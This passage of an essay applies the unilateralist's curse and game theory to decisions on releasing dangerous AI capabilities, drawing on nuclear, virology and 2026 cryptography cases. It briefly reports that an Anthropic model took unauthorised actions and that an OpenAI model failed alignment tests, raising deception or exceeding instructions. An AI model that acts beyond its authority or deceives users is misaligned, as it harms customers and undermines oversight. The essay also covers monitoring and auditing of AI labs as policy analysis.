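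Bostrom and colleagues also assumed that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it. That holds for publishing a secret, but a company offering monitored access is doing something different from one publishing open weights, so a rival's decision not to publish its weights is little evidence against a monitored service.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. A party that is trying to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to do this, and the five-developer example shows how well each would work:

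| Rule | Harmful release (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial release (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 58% | over 99% |
| Any developer may release, but only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One named developer decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of the five decides | 3% | 97% |
| The five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | under 1% | 42% |

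Deliberation comes closest to averaging the estimates, because the developers share their data and reasoning and many of the errors cancel out. But this takes time, the developers may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be dangerous. A company that asks four rivals whether to release its model, and shows them how the model breaks into a bank, has already disclosed part of what it was worried about. People also often still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

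A developer can instead correct its own estimate without consulting anyone. It assumes that it is the most optimistic of the five and asks what a release would be worth in that case, because its decision changes the outcome only then. Sensible bidders at an auction reason the same way when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In an example with values centred on zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 with two parties, or above 1 with four. They accept that people may be unable to reason like this in practice, and that real benefits and harms rarely come as a single number. An AI company also may not know how many rivals have a comparable model.

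The remaining approach is for a developer to keep its opinion but let the group decide what it does, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought." It might follow an existing law, accept a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though hardly anyone would accept that rule. In 1974, a large group of biologists came close to this approach when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). The pause held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

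Deferring to a group requires deciding who belongs to it. A vote among companies able to release a model excludes the hospitals and banks that a bad decision would harm. It also excludes any company that could have built such a model but judged it a bad idea, so the voters are more optimistic than the industry as a whole. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them. They also ask whether a party that intends to go ahead regardless of the result should have a vote.

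National law has a similar limit. It can determine whether developers in one country may release a capability, but countries are then in the same position as individual developers, and the most permissive one decides for everyone. Criminals in London can download a model the day a company in Beijing publishes it, whatever British law requires of British companies.

A broader objection is that many people we now admire acted against the wishes of nearly all their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failures, that outsiders might have voted for the leak, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting a strong pressure to conform. *The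 Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, rejects the paper's emphasis and observes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

That is a fair warning about how people use the argument, but Ellsberg's case differs from an AI company's. The officials around him had their own reasons to keep the papers secret, so a vote among them would have been biased against disclosure. AI companies earn money and prestige by releasing models, so a vote among them would probably be biased towards release. A developer that is more eager to release than the rest therefore has less claim to be the only one acting on conscience.

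### Predicting the curse and fulfilling it

The curse helps explain why "someone will release it anyway" is so often a good prediction. Suppose one of the five developers correctly judges that a release would do harm. There is still a 50% chance that at least one of the other four will go ahead. But they would do so because they had overestimated the benefits, so the prediction is no reason to think that the release is a good idea. If the cautious developer releases the model because of that prediction, it raises the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 100%.

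A developer can also learn from what other developers have already decided. Suppose that a release is equally likely, before anyone studies it, to be worth +1 or −1. A developer with a positive estimate can then be 84% confident that the release would do good. If it learns that the other four all reached negative estimates, its confidence should fall below 1%. It should be much less worried if the other four have not built the model yet, because they have not judged whether to release it. A developer that draws a conclusion from its rivals' silence therefore has to know whether they decided against release or have not yet built the model.

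The prediction is still useful. A developer that expects a careless rival to publish has a good reason to warn software makers and help them write patches, whether or not it releases anything itself.

### Withholding a model is a decision too

Developers can reply that they decide for everyone whatever they do. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, Mozilla would have had to find the flaws in Firefox some other way, and Firefox users would have had no say in that. Anthropic also decided alone who counted as a defender when it chose its first Glasswing partners. A small hospital could object to being left out as reasonably as it could to a general release.

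The reply is correct, and the symmetry between releasing and vetoing supports it. But withholding a model is a veto only if nobody else can release a comparable one, so a company with four equal rivals can't deny the capability to the world. The reply is therefore in tension with the first premise of the race argument, because the sooner others will have the capability, the less one company's refusal decides for everyone else. If rivals are years behind, the refusal is a real veto, but the company is not in a race.

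A refusal is also easier to reverse than publishing weights, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is more serious when a step is irreversible. This is a reason to prefer small steps, though delay can also do irreversible harm.

Releasing a capability to defenders first is a smaller decision than publishing the weights, but it gives the company the power to choose who gets access. The company could reduce that power by publishing its criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal to somebody outside the company. An appeal would give a rejected applicant, such as a small hospital, a hearing, though it would not settle whether the model should exist.

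### The uranium papers

Scientists have faced similar choices about publishing dangerous results. In early 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, the splitting might spread from atom to atom and make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February and suggested that physicists might keep such results to themselves. In March, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues found the extra neutrons and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

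Joliot's team published the same discovery in *Nature* that month. When Szilard's allies asked the French to withhold further results, the team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work. In April the team published an estimate that each split produced between three and four neutrons, and the Americans released their own papers.

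Keeping the secret required every laboratory to agree, so Joliot's team of three could end it alone. They decided for everyone, without consulting any government or any member of the public.

Joliot's team was right that others were making the discovery. The New York physicists made it at almost the same time. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, also noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and guessed correctly that others were doing similar experiments. But publication probably affected how quickly governments took notice. Physicists in Germany wrote to their authorities about uranium explosives in the same month that the French estimate appeared.

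Withholding worked better a year later, when American physicists agreed to hold back papers on uranium. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. In 1941 a German measurement wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this error slowed the Germans. Still, capable German scientists were working on the same problem and did not have the answer, so working on it did not mean that they would soon have every result.

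Rotblat's own decision is closer to the race argument. He first vowed to tell nobody what he had found, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that he thereby set off Britain's bomb project on his own initiative. He later left the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His forecast had some basis, since a German programme did exist, but he was wrong about how far it would get, and the project he had helped to start continued after he changed his mind.

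### Bird flu and horsepox

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

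This was much more consultation than Szilard and Joliot managed. Flu researchers also agreed to a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. But the outsiders were asked whether to publish a method that already existed, after the laboratories and their funders had decided to create the viruses.

Supporters of the work made two claims about inevitability. The first was that the results could no longer be kept secret, because Fouchier had presented his at a conference and many people had seen the manuscripts. Somebody could have checked this by asking what those people knew and whether they could have repeated the work. The second was that nature might produce such a virus anyway, since some of the mutations already existed in wild viruses. Without a date, this claim is almost impossible to refute, because the virus might always appear later.

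The decision on horsepox involved fewer people. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta built the virus, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Evans told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, after he had done it. A drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine supported the research. Critics objected that the method would help anyone who wanted to make smallpox itself. Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its own committee had reviewed the risks.

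Academic publishing resembles the case of the five developers, because an author needs only one journal to accept a paper. Several journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for dangerous information, and Bostrom and colleagues thought this may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse. Screening helps less if an author can submit a rejected paper to another journal, whose editors may not know why the others refused it.

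Evans argued that synthesizing horsepox had been a matter of time since 2002, when other researchers built the polio virus from scratch. His experiment proved that it was possible, but not that somebody else would have done it soon. The gap since 2002 suggests that it wasn't easy. The horsepox genome is nearly thirty times as long as polio's, and no one had published a synthetic virus of that family in the meantime. Nobody can now find out whether another team would have done it unaided, because every later team can read the paper.

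### Two kinds of disclosure in cryptography

By 2026 the same choices had come up in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. A Google team announced a quantum computing result through a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without revealing how to obtain it. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* compares this choice with the 1940 decision by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls not to publish their calculation of how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed.

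AI models then began to find weaknesses themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a July attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method not yet adopted as a standard. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and the designers withdrew the proposal within 17 hours of publication. Anthropic had consulted the people who could act on the finding, and they had weeks to check it.

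The November discovery affected far more people. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, so governments have been urging a move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such machines. Several of the new American standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An Anthropic model found a much faster quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind these standards. Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, on 16 November. It published them on 30 November, the same day the panel issued its own assessment.

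The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack doesn't break the standards, but means their security would grow more slowly than expected if they were scaled up in a certain way. At their present size, the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, and older attacks need less computation. The panel expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue the move, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems so that a method can be replaced quickly.

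The two weeks gave readers a careful explanation along with the result, but the secret got out. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Somebody else then used AI models to guess the title. Rumours of something much worse were already spreading. Since the attack was no immediate danger, Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't published as soon as the rumours began. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, disagreed and blamed commentators who would not wait for the assessment, though she conceded that announcing the panel had fed the speculation.

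Aaronson has the better argument on timing, because defenders had no patch to prepare and the rumours were more alarming than the facts. But as the leak shows, anyone consulted about a secret can also reveal it. If each of thirty people has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. A developer that consults more widely to avoid one form of the curse therefore increases the risk of another, in which one of the people consulted leaks the secret.

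Two days later, some of the rumours turned out to have a basis. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move immediately. AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries about encryption already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the new American standards.

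| | Lattice attack | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | Selected cryptographers | The US government, later some companies and allied agencies |
| What the public learned | The full method and a panel's assessment | That weaknesses exist, but not how to exploit them |
| What defenders could do | Continue the move and allow for better attacks | Move to the new standards sooner |
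| Who can check the danger | Any competent cryptographer | Only those with access to the findings |

Withholding the method makes more sense here than it would for most software flaws, because defenders don't need it. The replacement standards already exist, and a bank can adopt them without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. Publishing the attack would have helped attackers at once, while the bank would still have needed months or years to switch.

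However, the silence leaves organisations unsure what to replace first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some early reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the advisory's wording that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or badly weakened, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. A small company has to choose between such guesses, while Cloudflare knows at least part of the answer. Rival laboratories also learn from the warning that there is something to find.

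Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery valid but saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for moving the most important systems to this protection, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their own systems by mid-2027. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read when they can, so both dates are too late for some secrets.

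A government with some claim to represent the public took part in the decision, whereas none did when Joliot's team published. But it was only one government, and people everywhere use the same encryption, so the decision could affect a bank in Nairobi that had no more say in it than Firefox users had over Mythos Preview.

Both companies also argued that others were likely to find the weaknesses, since American laboratories are not the only ones. They cited Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser, a prizewinning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argued that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to a few laboratories or countries. She therefore wanted researchers to be careful about disclosure but not to slow down the research. The companies took the likelihood of discovery by others as a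 reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to hurry defenders along, but not as a reason to publish the attack, which the crudest version of the race argument would recommend.

Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which is some evidence that a third will too. The evidence would be more useful if outsiders knew whether the two had found the same weaknesses and how much time passed between the discoveries. The companies are keeping the exact dates secret, so for now only they and the officials they briefed can judge how long the rest of the world has before others can do the same.

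## When every developer reasons the same way

A developer who predicts that others will release a capability anyway is predicting the behavior of companies that expect the same of it. If each one releases its model because it expects the rest to, every prediction comes true. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this can happen even if every developer judges the benefits correctly and agrees that it would be better if they all waited.

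*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) described the same loop between countries. American AI companies were warning their government that whoever led in AI would gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. If Chinese leaders believed those warnings, they had good reason to try to catch up, and their efforts would then seem to confirm the warnings. Werner thought the warnings might affect how hard China tries, but that its chances of catching up depend far more on other things, such as its researchers and the methods and models that companies like Meta have published.

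### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. Without knowing the other's choice, each has to decide whether to release its model to everyone or only to vetted defenders. The table gives invented scores for one developer, and the rival's scores follow the same pattern. Higher scores are better, and they cover everything the developer cares about, such as income, reputation and public safety.

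| This developer | Its rival | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Releases | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Releases | Releases | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Releases | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in which result a developer likes best. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer most wants to be the only one to release, perhaps because it would win all the customers. A developer scores one point more by releasing than by holding back, whatever its rival does, so both release and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

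In the assurance game, the best outcome for each developer is that both hold back, and the worst is holding back alone. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back scores 4p on average and releasing scores 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 50%. If both developers start at 60%, both hold back, and if both start at 40%, both release. Each developer's expectation about its rival proves right in both cases. Only those expectations differ between the cases, so correctly predicting a rival's release doesn't show that the release was unavoidable.

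A developer that says it is releasing a model only because its rivals will is describing the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would release the model even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back, so predicting what they will do would make no difference. A developer that makes the race argument sincerely should therefore be willing to hold back if the others do, and should want to find out whether they would.

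The forecast isn't self-fulfilling if some rival will release regardless of what the others do. Z.ai and Moonshot published their weights while the leading American companies kept theirs private, which suggests that open release was worthwhile for them even when others held back. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI trusted each other completely and both waited, an open-weight equivalent could still appear a few months later. Their restraint would give defenders those months, which may or may not be enough.

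### Telling the two games apart

The best evidence of whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game is what one does when it knows that a rival is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would take full advantage. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI kept the safeguards on its public models and reserved more permissive ones for vetted defenders. OpenAI therefore showed some restraint, though it may have had other reasons, such as fear of being blamed for an attack. Companies could also use their own sales data to estimate how many customers they would gain by releasing alone. If customers switch back as soon as the rival catches up, releasing alone is worth less and an assurance game is more likely.

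*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. But support for a rule that binds everyone is weak evidence of which game developers are in, because they would prefer joint restraint to a joint release in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in what would make developers keep the rule. In an assurance game, it is enough for each developer to see that the others are complying, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to punish cheating.

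Developers also release new models every few months, so they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, and from then on always releases. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that releases first gains one point immediately and loses two in every later round. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three. This reasoning fails if a developer believes the next model will decide the race, because it then expects no later rounds in which to lose points.

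### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who wins, and at one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

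When capability ranges from 0 to 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by abandoning all its precautions. With that range and maximum enmity, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Number of teams | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
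| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually increase the danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning by skill alone. Knowing how capable each team is also increases it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the second team gives up trying to overtake it. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of full precautions, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about its own position or anyone else's can't cut its precautions in response to a close rival.

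Both results have exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With capability ranging from 0 to 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Making every team's capability public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

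AI companies in 2026 are close to the case where everyone knows everything, because AISI, Epoch AI and others publish comparisons of their models. But for Armstrong and colleagues, that case means knowing what rivals can do, not what precautions they take. In the assurance game, learning that a rival is holding back makes it safer to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with a single winner. Several companies can sell an AI model that finds software flaws, so coming second is less bad for them than losing is for a team in that race.

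Enmity may be the easiest part to change. With five teams that know nothing about each other, halving it cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A company can have high enmity without hating its competitors, since it may think that it is the only responsible one. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticised a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open as an option. Under it, the careful companies would build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik argued that this is equivalent to cruder calls to win the race, because the reasoning behind both is that AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that "we" should therefore speed up. If each of two companies thinks it is the good one, each wants to be the only one ahead, and an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

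### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written a version of the race argument into their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards a model needs before the company releases it. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

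The best reason for such a clause is that safeguards can lose their purpose. If criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere with no filters, a filter at OpenAI mostly blocks defenders. Anthropic made a related argument in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause the training of models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It wrote in its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. A clause can also deter rivals from dropping their safeguards to win customers, since they gain less if they know that OpenAI will relax its own in response. The threat to release in later rounds supports restraint in the repeated game in much the same way.

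The objection is that, under this clause, if one company lowers its safeguards, the others may follow, and nothing in the policy requires them to raise their safeguards again. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI's third condition, meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", stops two companies from undercutting each other endlessly, because each has to keep its safeguards above the other's. But it ties the minimum to the laxest developer in the field. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's attack tasks, so a company could satisfy this condition with almost no safeguards.

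The protection therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's judgement that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. That should be hard to claim for a model much stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but OpenAI makes the judgement itself, and small increases in risk at several companies can still add up. The framework can also lead to the same result less noticeably. Even in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal safety group already takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose how much a rival's release affected those decisions.

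OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still using it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cyber security. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new practices as still in progress. OpenAI's requirements had meanwhile become stricter, though in response to its own accident and not to a rival's caution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring of the company's most capable models took roughly 20% extra computing power.

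Anthropic's clause may be broader. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) says the February policy "essentially permits" the company to release models it has classified as dangerous if competitors have released comparably risky ones first. "Essentially" suggests that this is a paraphrase of the policy. Anthropic continued to withhold Mythos Preview from the public after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

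If all the leading companies have policies like these, the result resembles the assurance game. The policies permit all of them to stay strict or all of them to become lax. Much then depends on which company moves first, and that may be one with no such policy.

### What restraint did in 2026

Leading developers held back several times in the second half of 2026, mostly because of how their own models behaved. Constantin reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and put its largest run on hold. That same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. The pause lasted several weeks and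 followed two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

In late September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends.

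These decisions don't show that one company's restraint led another to hold back, because each company had its own problems. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been good business. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions harms the company's customers, so OpenAI might have shelved it without considering what rivals would do. Misuse is a harder test of restraint, because criminals' victims are mostly not the company's customers.

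Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said the company had also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

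The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a computer model in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next generation of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the group's modelling to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low.

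The six-week delay sets Anthropic back only a few days because the company postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing models can go on improving their methods, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have in November. On these figures, continued research makes up more than nine tenths of the lost time.

Anthropic's other new measure is shorter but may have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that applying this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The delays add up because the wait repeats with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A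 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attributed the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

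None of these estimates shows how rivals will respond. In the assurance game, a rival that thinks there is a 45% chance that others will hold back releases its model. If Anthropic's delay raises that figure to 55%, the rival holds back too, and a delay worth three days has led to one that might last months. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same delay only gives the rival more customers. It could even make the next stage more dangerous if it lets a competitor draw level, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful.

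Amodei argues that rivals do respond. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. This is an executive's account of his own company, but outsiders could check it by comparing when each company adopted a given safeguard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and so encourages others to join that race too. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

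A company could learn more about its rivals by making its pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading laboratory stop its frontier training, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if others don't follow. This limits the company's loss if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and may bring about joint restraint if it is an assurance game. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge whether rivals were following from ambiguous evidence, which companies are not used to acting on. A rival might claim to have paused while continuing its research in private.

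### Auditors, standards and the antitrust suit

Outside auditors could reduce that ambiguity. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic had also begun working with evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. Evaluators with this access can see whether a training run has really stopped, which rivals can't tell from a press release.

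The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, extends outside auditing to more of the industry. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. The accord could give the six companies more reason to trust each other, but it doesn't cover Z.ai or Moonshot, whose open-weight models are the best evidence for the claim that others "will have it anyway".

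Auditing also needs a test that a dangerous model would fail. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt a model's development unless it convinces auditors that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so Westover expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. A company might then continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

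A shared standard for release would change the scores in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than one point for releasing early would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. The American government has taken a small step towards a common rule. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an executive order that asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. If every company complies, none of them falls behind another by waiting.

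OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on training as well. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other proposals, partly because a company could cheat. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would score badly whenever a Z came up in the text, so it could appear weaker than it was.

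Such agreements carry a legal risk in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

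Whatever the court decides, the suit makes cooperation in the assurance game harder, because developers need to know each other's intentions and a company that fears a lawsuit will say less about its own. A conditional pause is especially awkward, because "we will hold back if you do" sounds like an offer. A law requiring every company to meet the same standard would avoid most of this difficulty, since each would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

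An American law would not bind Chinese companies, but it could still slow them down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that these companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse models and methods to steal.
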